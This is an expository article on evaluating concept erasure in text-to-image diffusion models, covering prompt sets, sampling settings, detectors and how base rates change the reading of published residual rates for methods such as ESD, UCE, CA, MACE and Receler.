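# Prompts and sampling settings in tests of concept erasure from image generators

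## What a concept erasure test measures

Concept erasure edits a text-to-image model, which makes pictures from written descriptions called prompts, so that it stops producing a chosen object, artistic style, person or kind of content, such as nudity. These models learn from enormous numbers of captioned web images, including copyrighted paintings, pornography and personal photographs, and can produce similar images on request.

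Instead of erasing a concept, a developer can retrain the model on cleaned data, but this takes a lot of computation and works less well than one might hope. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a set of 4,703 test prompts, the new model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from the older version 1.4. Filtering the model's output takes far less computation, but anyone who has the code can switch the filter off. Most erasure methods change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so there is no separate filter to remove.

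The target concept is the object, style, person or content that the editor wants to remove. The base model is the model before editing, and the erased model is the same model after editing.

### From noise to a picture

Most erasure research uses Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, often version 1.4. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide it into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. A denoising network starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the encoded prompt at each step. This produces a compressed picture, which a decoder expands to full size. The prompt affects the picture through the denoising network's cross-attention layers, which link words to regions of the image.

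Anyone who runs such a model has to choose a few settings. The seed is a number that fixes the starting noise, so a new seed with the same prompt gives a different picture of the same description. Each pass of the network is a denoising step, and fifty steps is a common choice. The sampler is the algorithm for getting from one step to the next, and some samplers also add fresh noise along the way. The guidance scale sets how strongly generation is pushed towards matching the prompt.

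Erasure leaves this procedure alone and changes the network that carries it out. Five methods come up again and again:

- ESD, the method of Gandikota and colleagues, trains the denoising network to steer away from the target concept, using only a short text description and a frozen copy of the base model as teacher.
- UCE, from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, involves no training: a single calculation gives new cross-attention weights, so that an artist's name, for instance, has the effect that the word "art" had before.
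- CA, or Concept Ablation, from Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, retrains the model to answer prompts for the target concept with a broader "anchor" concept, so that "Grumpy Cat" yields some ordinary cat.
- MACE, from Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, combines a calculated edit like UCE's with a small trained add-on for each concept, and can erase up to 100 concepts at once.
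- Receler, from Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, adds a small "eraser" after each cross-attention layer and trains it against prompts optimised to bring the concept back.

Test results for ESD can depend on which of its two versions is used. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends on the words in the prompt. ESD-u changes the other layers and is meant to work regardless of the prompt. ESD and UCE are a few years old, and research has moved on to newer generators such as Flux, which is used in *FlowErase-OPD* (2026). But they are still the usual baselines. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), for example, includes both.

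### The test as an estimate

The current standard test, as described in *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), is to generate images from prompts for the target concept and then run a pretrained classifier, or detector, on them. The classifier varies with the concept. That paper uses one program for celebrity faces, another for nudity, and, for painting styles, a general image-text model that chooses among 1,119 artists.

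Written out in full, the procedure has more parts. The tester draws *n* prompts from some set and *m* seeds, fixes the guidance scale, the sampler and the number of steps, generates one image for every pair of prompt and seed, and counts the images in which the detector finds the target concept. The share of such images is the residual rate:

$$R = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} D\big(G_{\text{erased}}(p_i, s_j)\big)$$

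Here $G_{\text{erased}}(p_i, s_j)$ is the image that the erased model makes from prompt $p_i$ and seed $s_j$ at the chosen settings, and *D* is 1 if the detector finds the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The base rate *B* is computed the same way, with the base model in place of the erased model. The relative residual is *R* divided by *B*, the fraction of the original behaviour that remains.

Suppose a tester generates 50 images per model, using 10 prompts with 5 seeds each. The detector finds the concept in 40 of the base model's images and 4 of the erased model's. The base rate is 80%, the residual rate is 8%, and the relative residual is 8/80, or 10%.

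*R* is an estimate, because the 50 images are a sample of those that such prompts and seeds could produce, and another sample would give a somewhat different count. A count of zero therefore does not establish that the concept is gone. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) sketches a proof that if the erased model keeps even a weak trace of the concept at some steps, generation with added noise has a non-zero chance of producing an image of it. The proof assumes that this trace exists, but a test on a few dozen images could hardly rule it out.

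An erasure test needs a base rate because a concept can be absent from an image for reasons unrelated to erasure. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten object classes, one at a time, and generated 500 images of each from the prompt "an image of a [class name]". After erasure, the detector recognised cassette players in 0.6% of images and French horns in 0.4%. With the base model, it had recognised them in 15.6% and 99.6%, so the relative residuals are 3.8% and 0.4%, nearly a tenfold difference. The base rate for cassette players may be low because the model draws them badly or because the detector fails to recognise them, and the count can't show which. Erasure worked less well on churches, which fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, and the edit tended to remove the crosses but leave the building.

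An erasure method can score well mostly because the base model rarely produced the concept in the first place. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, tested MACE on 50 celebrities. The residual rate was 2.7% for prompts with the person's name and 2.1% for short descriptions without the name. But the base model showed the right person in 89.7% of images when given the name and in only 4.0% when given the description, which left almost nothing to erase. The relative residual is therefore about 3% for names and about 50% for descriptions.

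Some testers avoid the problem by using only prompts that reliably produce the concept before erasure. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) accepts a prompt only if Stable Diffusion 1.4 shows the concept with all five seeds, and uses 200 such prompts per concept. This pushes the base rate close to 100%, so the residual rate and the relative residual are nearly equal. The choice seems sensible, but the result then describes only prompts that evoke the concept strongly, which most prompts do not. The paper also reports results for Stable Diffusion 3, where screening on version 1.4 does not guarantee a high base rate. Reporting the base rate for that model would show whether the prompts work there too.

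Papers use different names for these quantities, which makes them easy to misread. Lu and colleagues' "efficacy" accuracy is a residual rate, so lower is better. Wei and colleagues' "erasing ability" is the share of images *without* the concept, so higher is better. A "percentage reduction" in nudity is one minus the relative residual.

A low residual rate isn't enough to call an erasure good, because a model that produced grey static for every prompt would have a rate of zero. Most papers therefore also report how well the erased model still generates everything else.

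### A score belongs to a whole set-up

Huang and colleagues tested the same erased models on two sets of prompts. One was the plain "A photo of {class}" for ten everyday classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The other had 50 ChatGPT paraphrases per class, which often don't name the object: for airplane, one of them describes a black stealth bomber low over a desert. The settings were the same for both, with 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. These are the averages over the ten classes, with the relative residuals worked out from them:

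| Model | Residual rate, plain prompts | Residual rate, paraphrases | Relative residual, plain prompts | Relative residual, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (base rate) | 96.1% | 87.9% | – | – |
| CA | 88.5% | 80.2% | 92% | 91% |
| ESD | 17.1% | 39.9% | 18% | 45% |
| UCE | 17.1% | 42.4% | 18% | 48% |
| Receler | 14.9% | 17.6% | 16% | 20% |

On plain prompts ESD, UCE and Receler are hard to tell apart. On paraphrases two of them leave nearly half of the original behaviour in place and the third leaves a fifth. Huang and colleagues designed Receler for exactly this kind of prompt, so it is no surprise that it does well here, but the rise for ESD and UCE is a fact about those models whoever measured it. (CA hardly removes these broad classes at all. Its designers tested it on particular characters, styles and memorised images.)

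Two groups can get very different numbers even with nearly identical prompts. Lu and colleagues used UCE to erase "automobile" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found automobiles in 4.7% of 200 images. Huang and colleagues erased the same concept from the same model with the same method, and used almost the same prompts and the same sampler and number of steps, but found automobiles in 46.0% of 150 images. Chance can't explain a gap that large with this many images. One group detected automobiles with CLIP, which matches a whole image to a caption, and the other used GroundingDINO, which searches the image for a named object and may well pick up a small car in the background. Each group had also made its own edited model. Neither paper isolates the cause, so it is unclear which difference mattered more.

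Nudity scores also differ between papers, though less sharply. In their ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues report a fall from 796 images to 134 on the 4,703 test prompts, a reduction of 83%. In the later UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues report a 64% reduction for ESD-u on the same prompts and don't explain the difference.

A tester can't say whether a model still produces cars after erasure without also stating the prompts, seeds, guidance scale, sampler, number of steps and detector. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) fixes several of these in advance, so nobody can adjust them to favor a method. It uses a set list of 4,703 prompts and generates one image for each, with the seed and guidance scale specified in the dataset and a fixed threshold for the nudity detector.

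### Three questions that a test can answer

Most disagreements about whether an erasure "worked" seem to come from people asking different things.

The narrowest test measures whether the concept's name still produces the concept. An artist may only want their name to stop producing imitations, and ESD-x is designed for roughly that. This test needs name prompts, which contain the name of the target concept. One or a few fixed templates with many seeds are enough, and the base rate is usually high, so the results are fairly easy to interpret. Lu and colleagues call success here "efficacy" and distinguish it from "generality", which is success on synonyms.

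A company that offers an image generator to the public probably cares more about whether ordinary users would encounter the concept. Testing this requires the prompts and settings that users actually use, with the prompts in roughly their real proportions. Many of these prompts won't mention the concept at all. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, cite an earlier finding that a request for a "model" in an oil painting produces a nude about 13% of the time. The residual rate is the relevant figure here because it measures how often a user gets an unwanted image, while the relative residual measures how much of the problem the edit removed. The 4,703 prompts in the nudity tests come from real users, but Huang and colleagues describe them as prompts that produce inappropriate images, so a rate measured on them is not the rate a typical user would see.

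The most demanding question is whether any ordinary wording can bring the concept back. Fuchi and Takagi took a model from which another method had erased Van Gogh's style, prompted it with "A painting of starry night", and got an image in that style. A tester looking for such cases needs many different description prompts, which describe the target concept without naming it. It makes sense to keep only those that evoke the concept in the base model, as Fuchi and Takagi do, because the others can't reveal anything about the erasure.

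An average is the wrong summary for this purpose. What counts is the worst prompt:

$$\max_i \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} D\big(G_{\text{erased}}(p_i, s_j)\big)$$

In the earlier example, 4 of 50 images were positive. If they come from four different prompts, each of those prompts brings the concept back one time in five. If all four come from a single prompt, that prompt works four times in five, and anyone who knows it can generate the concept more or less at will. The residual rate is 8% in both cases, so a tester who wants to know whether any prompt reliably brings the concept back has to report results for each prompt, with enough seeds to make each rate meaningful. One prompt that works reliably is enough to show that the concept can still be generated, but a hundred failed prompts don't rule out that another would work.

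Ordinary prompts exclude those that an algorithm has optimised to defeat the erasure. Those prompts are used in a different kind of test, and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* reports the results separately as an attack success rate.

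## Prompts that name the concept: templates and sentences written by language models

A template is a fixed sentence with a gap for the concept, such as "a photo of X" or "a painting in the style of X". The tester puts each target concept in the gap and generates images from a list of seeds. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses five templates, where X is the class name: "An image of X", "A painting of X", "A picture of X", "A photo of X" and "X" alone. With 30 seeds per template, this gives 150 images per class, or 1,500 for the ten classes of everyday animals and vehicles.

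Templates are popular because nobody has to write or check hundreds of sentences, and another lab can rebuild the whole prompt set from one line of the paper. Every concept gets the same wording, so a difference in results between cats and trucks can't come from better sentences for one of them. The name is almost the only content of the prompt, so the model usually draws the concept (Weng and colleagues' base rate is 96.1%).

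That high base rate holds for objects and much less for other kinds of concept. Wei and colleagues, in their EMMA benchmark, use one template for each kind and generate 30 images per prompt. These are their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and for ESD, converted from their "erasing ability" scores:

| Kind of concept | Template | Base rate | ESD's residual rate | Relative residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
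| 79 objects | an image of X | 94.3% | 10.3% | 11% |
| 50 celebrities | a photo of X | 89.7% | 3.2% | 4% |
| 40 art styles | a photo in the style of X | 67.8% | 1.7% | 3% |
| 7 kinds of unsafe content | a X photo | 52.9% | 19.5% | 37% |
| 30 brand logos | an image with X logo | 42.7% | 9.9% | 23% |

ESD's residual rate is about 10% for both objects and logos. But the detector finds the right logo in fewer than half of the base model's images, so ESD leaves about twice as large a share of the original behaviour for logos as for objects. The prompts' wording may partly explain some of the low base rates. "A photo in the style of Claude Monet" is an odd way to ask for a Monet, and a template with the word "painting" might work better.

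### What the early papers used

The papers that introduced ESD, CA, UCE and MACE all relied on name prompts. In the single-template object test by Gandikota and colleagues, ESD lowered the average over ten classes from 78.2% to 12.6%. That average includes the cassette player, which had an unusually low base rate.

*Separable Multi-Concept Erasure from Diffusion Models* (2024) drops the cassette player because the classifier's accuracy on it is below 50%, and generates 250 images for each of the other nine classes. Leaving out this class from the ESD results would raise the average base rate to 85.2% and the average residual rate to 13.9%. The residual rate would still be about 16% of the base rate, so in this case the omission hardly affects comparisons that divide by the base rate, but it has more effect on comparisons of raw averages between papers.

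To test the erasure of artists, Gandikota and colleagues wrote 40 generic prompts, such as "Art by [artist]" and "A reproduction of the famous art of [artist]", for each of five artists or series, and used four seeds per prompt. Instead of a detector, they used 13 people, who looked at five real works and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a further image was by the same artist. The base model's images averaged 3.21 and ESD-x's 1.12. Genuine works by the artist averaged only 3.85, and works by a similar human artist 3.16, so the useful range of the scale is narrower than 1 to 5.

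Gandikota and colleagues already used a language model in a small way, asking ChatGPT for 20 prompts per artist for their example images. *TRCE* (2025) also uses 20 prompts per artist, in a test that erases Van Gogh and the contemporary painter Kelly McKernan. It takes these settings from earlier papers but uses GPT-4o to judge the style.

Kumari and colleagues used ten prompts and 200 images per concept for CA, or 20 images per prompt. Their prompts are more detailed than a bare template. The Van Gogh set includes women working in a garden and a field with mountains behind it. But five of the ten prompts describe trees and two more describe a wheat field, so there are fewer than ten different scenes. Olive trees, wheat fields and the starry night are also famous Van Gogh subjects, so his name is not the only hint in the prompt.

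The UCE and MACE papers cover more concepts than earlier work. Wei and colleagues count ten objects and up to 1,000 artists in the UCE paper, all prompted by name. The MACE paper covers ten objects, 100 celebrities and 100 styles. Its object test uses a plain photo template, much like ESD's, and synonyms for the object names. Wei and colleagues list nine papers that introduced erasure methods between 2023 and 2026. All nine use prompts that contain the concept's name, and six use only such prompts.

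### Sentences written by a language model

A user who wants a picture of Pikachu will probably describe what Pikachu is doing and where, rather than type only "an image of Pikachu". A language model can write thousands of these more detailed prompts, and two recent benchmarks show how testers generate them.

The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB), presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten art styles, ten fictional characters, and three kinds of unsafe content. It builds its prompts in two steps.

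In the first step, the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 lists about 15 broad attributes that could describe the concept in a picture. For Pikachu, these include environment, action, accessories and posture. For styles, the model is told to list things that appear in the artist's works and to leave out pure technique, such as brush strokes. For unsafe content, the benchmark uses a variant of Llama modified so that it doesn't refuse requests.

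The second step combines the attributes at random into sets of one to three. Fifteen attributes allow 575 such sets. The language model writes the same number of prompts for each set drawn, so with 100 sets and a target of 1,000 prompts, it would write ten per set. The tester instructs the model to describe natural, easily pictured scenes and not to reuse a sentence pattern. One prompt for the set "accessories, posture, position" describes Pikachu on its hind legs, holding a small umbrella against the rain.

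HUB checks whether a prompt works while judging the images, not beforehand. Its detector, a vision-language model, receives three images from the base model and one from the erased model, all made with the same prompt. If none of the base model's images shows the target concept, the detector outputs "wrong" and gives no verdict. Otherwise it compares the erased model's image with the other three, feature by feature, and outputs "yes", "no" or "idk".

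This filter is fairly lenient. A prompt that produces the concept one time in three has a 70% chance of showing it in at least one of three images, and a prompt that produces it one time in ten still has a 27% chance. A rule that all five seeds must show the concept would pass the one-in-three prompt less than once in 200 tries. HUB therefore keeps many weak prompts, which makes it more like ordinary use.

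*EAR* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) filters the prompts in its set, ECGVF (Erase Concept Generator and Visual Filter), before the test. Its erasure method is for autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text.

Six language models write the prompts in pairs: Kimi, Doubao, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. One prompt in each pair names the target concept, and the other keeps the same sentence structure but replaces the concept with something else. Each model writes ten pairs per round for three rounds, for a total of 180 pairs, presumably for each concept.

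Janus-Pro, the image generator that Fan and colleagues plan to edit, then draws an image from each prompt. A classifier checks both images, using ResNet-50 for objects, a style classifier for artists and NudeNet for nudity. This filter removes a pair if the first image lacks the target concept or the second contains it.

Fan and colleagues don't state how many of the 180 pairs pass the filter. They should, because the share rejected for lacking the concept would roughly estimate how often the base model misses it before any selection. After filtering, the base model's rate is 100% for both churches and Van Gogh, and erasure lowers it to 11% and 8%, respectively. The 100% is probably due in large part to the filter, since the same classifiers choose the prompts and score the test, so we can't conclude from it that Janus-Pro draws a church whenever someone asks for one.

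### When the test repeats the training prompts

Most erasure methods train on prompts that contain the target concept's name. If the test prompts use the same wording, a low residual rate may mean only that the model learned to respond differently to that wording.

To erase Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues asked ChatGPT in one instruction for 210 captions containing the word "cat". They used the first 200 for training and the last ten for testing, with "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat". Testing on new captions is better than reusing the training ones. But ChatGPT wrote both sets from the same instruction, so the test can only show that the erasure carries over to more captions of that kind.

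For styles, Kumari and colleagues took the test captions from real paintings, a separate source from the training prompts, but the two sets overlap in the phrase that names the artist. For training, they appended "in the style of" and the artist's name, or a close variant, to general painting prompts. Seven of their ten Van Gogh test prompts contain exactly that phrase.

Their spelling test compared a version of CA that edits only the stored representation of the words with one that edits the cross-attention layers. The first version did as well or better on correctly spelled names. With a small misspelling, however, it still generated the target concept, while the second remained effective. A test that used only the spelling from training would therefore have favoured the version that is easier to get around.

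Fan and colleagues both trained and tested on ECGVF prompts for churches and Van Gogh, where the relative residuals were 11% and 8%. For nudity, they trained on one outside dataset and tested on another, with 1,539 prompts. The rate fell from 57.7% to 24.8%, a relative residual of 43%. Unfamiliar wording may explain part of the difference, but the nudity prompts also rely on metaphor and hints, the training prompts had not gone through the filter, and nudity may be harder to erase.

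Testing the training wording makes sense when the problem is the model's response to that wording. Kumari and colleagues also erased eight memorised images, which the base model reproduced almost exactly when given particular captions. Erasure reduced the average share of images that closely matched the memorised one from 60.1% to 0.3%. This result doesn't rule out getting the same images in other ways.

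The effect of overlap between training and test prompts is easy to check. Anyone who publishes an erased model can also publish its training prompts. A tester can then add a few templates that are not among them and report those results separately. If the concept appears about as often with the new templates as with the others, the overlap probably didn't matter much.

### Other problems with written sentences

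Longer sentences give the model more ways to leave the concept out. One HUB prompt describes Ariana Grande in a black jumpsuit in front of a city skyline, with a hot air balloon overhead. Stable Diffusion drew the jumpsuit and the skyline but no balloon. The omission doesn't matter when the target concept is the singer, but if the target were "hot air balloon", the image would count as a successful erasure even for a method that did nothing. Testers can catch this problem by running the base model on every prompt and looking for sentences in which the concept is a background detail.

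A prompt can also name the artist as the subject of the picture instead of the source of its style. One of HUB's prompts for the style of Édouard Manet places Manet himself at an outdoor café at sunset. The detector compared the man's beard, hat and white shirt with the reference images, as well as the brushwork and colours, and classified the concept as present. A model with the style erased could still paint a bearded man at a café without imitating Manet. The language model wrote this prompt even though it was instructed to write prompts that clearly evoke the artist's style, so somebody needs to read at least a sample of its output.

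Some of HUB's prompts for violence never use the word, which is a different fault, at least in a test of name prompts. One describes a city under aerial bombardment. These are description prompts, and a tester who wants to measure the effect of the name has to separate them from the rest.

The prompts also lack variety. HUB's attribute list for Ariana Grande has both "environment" and "surroundings", both "accessories" and "jewelry", and separate entries for posture, gesture and body language, so many of the 575 possible sets are nearly the same. The sentences also share a style, describing a single subject in a tidy scene full of props, whereas real users write fragments and lists of keywords and make typing errors. Fan and colleagues use six language models to reduce the bias of any one of them, which seems sensible, but all six got the same structured instructions. I expect their sentences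 to resemble each other more than they resemble a hurried user's prompts.

A set of 1,000 sentences written by a language model still covers more situations than the template "a photo of X", even if the sentences are somewhat similar. Because of that similarity, the advantage is smaller than the number of sentences suggests.

### When the name runs into another word

Wei and colleagues include a "prefix" test, in which they attach another word to the front of the concept's name without a space, so that "cat" becomes "cutecat". The added word can be a noun, an adjective, an emotion, a verb ending in "-ing" or a preposition. They pick two words of each type at random, which gives ten compounds per concept, and put each compound in the usual template.

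At first sight ESD does slightly better here than with the plain name. For objects, its erasing ability rises from 89.7% to 91.0%. But Stable Diffusion 1.4, with nothing erased, already misses the object in 23.9% of images, against 5.7% with the plain name. The base rate has dropped from 94.3% to 76.1%, and that changes the comparison:

| Method | Residual rate, plain name | Residual rate, prefix | Relative residual, plain name | Relative residual, prefix |
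|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 83.5% | 73.1% | 89% | 96% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 9.0% | 11% | 12% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 13.2% | 18% | 17% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.9% |

The residual rates for CA and ESD fall, but their relative residuals rise slightly. ESD's apparent improvement comes from prompts that work less well on any model. MACE's relative residual nearly doubles from a very low level, but MACE remains the best of the four by a wide margin.

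It is less clear why the base model struggles. The text encoder may break a run-together word into unfamiliar pieces. For objects, the added noun also names another object, so a picture of a bicycle would be a fair response to a prompt containing "bicyclecat". But the base model's miss rate rises just as visibly in other categories, from 10.3% to 24.7% for celebrities and from 57.3% to 79.4% for logos.

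Few people would type such a word on purpose, so the prefix test has little to do with ordinary use. It is more useful for checking whether erasure depends on the exact form of the name, and for these four methods, erasure mostly doesn't. EMMA also includes descriptions that leave out the name, which are a harder test.

### One method, three scores

Three papers report quite different residual rates for ESD on prompts that name the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* reports 3.6% for ESD-x, Wei and colleagues report 10.3% for objects, and Weng and colleagues report 26.5%. Since all three used prompts of this kind, a reader might conclude that small changes in wording have a sevenfold effect.

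The papers also test different concepts. In Weng and colleagues' test, which uses the same templates, seeds and detector for every class, ESD's residual rate is 10.0% for birds and 59.3% for automobiles. Weng and colleagues suggest that automobiles are harder to suppress because they look so varied. The whole gap between the papers could therefore come from the choice of classes rather than the wording of the prompts.

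The detectors also differed. Weng and colleagues used GroundingDINO. Wei and colleagues used ML-Decoder, a classifier trained on everyday objects, after comparing it with two alternatives on images they had labelled by hand. ML-Decoder's accuracy was 97% on the base model's images but between 65% and 70% on images from three erased models, where CLIP's was about 50%. Erased models often produce strange or half-formed objects, which may be why the detectors do worse on their images. With errors that large, two detectors could easily disagree by ten percentage points on the same set of images.

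Huang and colleagues' plain-prompt test allows a closer comparison, since it has the same ten classes, detector, guidance scale and number of steps as Weng and colleagues' test. The main difference in wording is that Huang and colleagues used one template and Weng and colleagues used five. The base rate is 96.1% in both papers. Receler's residual rate is 14.9% in one and 15.0% in the other, and UCE's is 17.1% and 18.5%. ESD's differs more, at 17.1% and 26.5%.

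If the four extra templates made the concepts much harder to suppress, they should have done so for UCE and Receler too. They could affect only ESD, but it seems more likely that the two groups tested different ESD models. "ESD" covers both ESD-x and ESD-u, and the amount of training varies. Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, while Wei and colleagues list 200. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester would have to run every template on the same erased model and publish a separate rate for each.

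## Prompts that reword or describe the concept without its name

A user can ask for a dog without writing "dog". Testers use four main kinds of wording to check whether an erasure still works in that case:

| Kind of wording | Target concept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Cat | "An image of a kitten" |
| Paraphrase of a whole prompt | Airplane | "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies" |
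| Short description | Converse logo | "Black canvas high-tops feature the iconic star circle emblem" |
| Long description | Van Gogh's style | Scenes of Arles and Saint-Rémy with starry nights, sunflowers and cypresses, thick brushwork, complementary colours and psychological intensity |

The airplane prompt comes from *Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and both descriptions come from Wei and colleagues. The kinds are not sharply distinct. "Jetliner" is nearly a synonym for "airplane", and "kitten" refers to only one sort of cat.

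### Why an edit to the name can miss a description

UCE edits only the cross-attention layers, so that "cat", for example, has the effect that "animal" had before. The other layers still hold what they learned about fur, whiskers and the shape of a cat's head. A prompt that describes these features can activate that knowledge through words the edit did not target.

The edit usually also affects reworded prompts in part, because the text encoder gives similar vectors (lists of numbers) to words with similar meanings. Xiong and colleagues measured how closely prompts line up with the vector direction for a concept, using 100 prompts that named the concept, 100 with a synonym and 100 about something else. For chairs, nudity, Van Gogh's style and the colour red, the synonym prompts scored much like the prompts with the name and well above the unrelated ones. An edit aimed at "chair" should therefore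 also affect "seat", though perhaps more weakly.

Sometimes no word in the prompt refers to the concept at all. Xiong and colleagues give the example of "a road", which still produces trees after "tree" is erased because the network has learned to put trees beside roads.

### Paraphrases of plain prompts

If this account is right, methods that depend on the words in the prompt should lose more when the words change. Xiong and colleagues tested seven erased models on the same ten everyday classes, and with the same ChatGPT paraphrases, as Huang and colleagues used for Receler. Their detector was OWL-ViT, which searches an image for a named object. The relative residuals here follow from their averages:

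| Model | Residual rate, plain prompts | Residual rate, paraphrases | Relative residual, plain prompts | Relative residual, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (base rate) | 99.1% | 87.2% | – | – |
| ESD-x | 22.2% | 63.2% | 22% | 72% |
| ESD-u | 12.5% | 39.4% | 13% | 45% |
| CA | 3.3% | 47.6% | 3% | 55% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 28.2% | 2% | 32% |
| MACE | 0.4% | 13.8% | 0.4% | 16% |
| Receler | 2.5% | 10.0% | 3% | 11% |
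| Semantic Surgery | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2% | 2% |

ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention layers, leaves far more of the concept when prompts are paraphrased than ESD-u, which changes the other layers. But ESD-u also does much worse on paraphrases, so changing layers outside cross-attention only partly solves the problem. MACE's residual rate rises from 0.40% to 13.80%, and Receler replaces it as the best of the older methods.

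Averages hide some much larger jumps. CA produced no birds at all from plain prompts and birds in 82% of images from paraphrases. (Its results also conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who found the object in 88.5% of CA's images from plain prompts for the same classes. A different detector is unlikely to explain a gap of 85 percentage points, so the two groups probably tested very different CA models.)

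Semantic Surgery, the paper's own method, does not change the model's weights. It estimates how strongly the encoded prompt contains the target concept and subtracts the concept in proportion. A detector then checks the image, and if the concept is still there, the system generates the image again with a stronger correction. The other methods in the table do not regenerate images. Without regeneration, Semantic Surgery's residual rates are 4.0% and 6.4%, which is still the best result on paraphrases.

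One of its settings shows how much a test that uses only concept names can miss. The method acts only if its estimate passes a threshold, normally 0.5. When Xiong and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.95, with the second try switched off, the residual rate rose from 4.0% to 4.5% on plain prompts and from 6.4% to 24.2% on paraphrases.

### Descriptions of 206 concepts

Wei and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests for their EMMA benchmark, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. It covers 206 concepts, from everyday objects to brand logos. The five methods tested are CA, ESD, UCE, MACE and Forget-Me-Not (FMN), which trains the model to ignore the concept's name. FMN runs on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the others on version 1.4.

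ChatGPT wrote ten synonyms or nicknames, five short descriptions and five long ones for each concept. Celebrities and artists have no synonyms in the set, since proper names rarely have any. For an object, Wei and colleagues asked ChatGPT for one sentence that avoids the word and its variants, then told it to add detail. With 30 images per prompt, the long descriptions of objects alone give 11,850 images per method.

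On names, erasure succeeds in 98.6% of images for MACE, 89.7% for ESD and 82.6% for UCE. On long descriptions the figures are 70.5%, 61.7% and 73.8%, so UCE goes from last of the three to first. Part of each success on descriptions is really the base model's failure to draw the object. The next table corrects for this, with the relative residual in brackets after each residual rate:

| Wording | Base rate | ESD | UCE | MACE |
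|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3% | 10.3% (11%) | 17.4% (18%) | 1.4% (1.5%) |
| Synonym | 59.1% | 17.9% (30%) | 19.9% (34%) | 9.5% (16%) |
| Short description | 70.7% | 32.4% (46%) | 22.0% (31%) | 23.6% (33%) |
| Long description | 76.8% | 38.3% (50%) | 26.2% (34%) | 29.5% (38%) |

Even after the correction, the methods rank differently on synonyms than on descriptions, with MACE clearly ahead only on synonyms. UCE leaves about a third of the original behaviour on all three wordings without the name, while ESD and MACE get worse as the wording moves further from the name. ESD does worst of the three on both kinds of description, although it is described in the paper's text, along with UCE, as best on prompts without the name.

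UCE leads MACE by only 3.3 percentage points on long descriptions. I wouldn't put much weight on that gap, because the detector's frequent errors on erased models' images could easily have produced it. MACE's loss of a 16-point lead is harder to attribute to those errors. UCE's lead also doesn't come from wider damage to the model, since UCE still draws similar objects correctly in 86.0% of images, compared with 79.4% for MACE and 74.6% for ESD.

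The replacement concepts may explain why UCE does worse on names. Wei and colleagues had UCE replace "cat" with "animal" and MACE replace it with "sky". A model that draws some animal when asked for a cat will sometimes draw a cat. It is less clear why UCE does better on descriptions.

CA and FMN barely erased objects under any wording. CA's higher success rate on long descriptions (21.2%, against 16.5% on names) isn't evidence of better erasure, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 23.2% on those descriptions with nothing erased.

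### When the base model can't follow the description

Celebrities are the extreme case. MACE's results for them showed that the base model draws the right person in only 4% of images from short descriptions, so it scores 96.0% on erasure with nothing erased. ESD's 99.2% and UCE's 99.7% therefore don't show whether erasure worked, as Wei and colleagues more or less concede, and CA's 90.7% is below the base model's score.

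The instructions to ChatGPT probably contributed. For celebrities, Wei and colleagues asked for distinctive traits, career highlights or cultural impact. A reader may recognize a singer from a description of their career, but an image generator needs information about what the face looks like.

Other kinds of concept have low base rates too. These are the relative residuals for long descriptions in each category:

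| Kind of concept | Base rate | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 76.8% | 50% | 34% | 38% |
| Unsafe content | 39.4% | 74% | 85% | 88% |
| Brand logos | 15.8% | 68% | 73% | 66% |
| Art styles | 10.9% | 41% | 55% | 63% |
| Celebrities | 7.5% | 28% | 4% | 32% |

On long descriptions of art styles, the base model fails to show the style in 89.1% of images. MACE's success rate is 93.1%, so the style still appears 63% as often as it does in the base model's images. UCE's advantage on objects doesn't carry over to styles, logos or unsafe content. The relative residuals in the bottom three rows are rough, because a few detector errors can change them a lot when the base model rarely shows the concept.

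Wei and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep the long versions of the unsafe prompts "fully safe" while conveying the essence of the concept. A model could therefore follow such a prompt faithfully and produce nothing that a detector should flag.

Wei and colleagues checked whether people understood the descriptions. Four native English speakers read 94 of them and picked the concept from five choices: the right one, two similar ones and two random ones. They were right 91% of the time on short descriptions and 93% on long ones. For celebrities they were right 93% of the time on both, although those prompts came from a set that almost never produces the right person on the base model. People can therefore understand a description that fails to produce the concept, so each description also has to be tested on the base model. The check covered fewer than 5% of the 2,060 descriptions, and choosing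 from a list is easier than naming the concept unaided.

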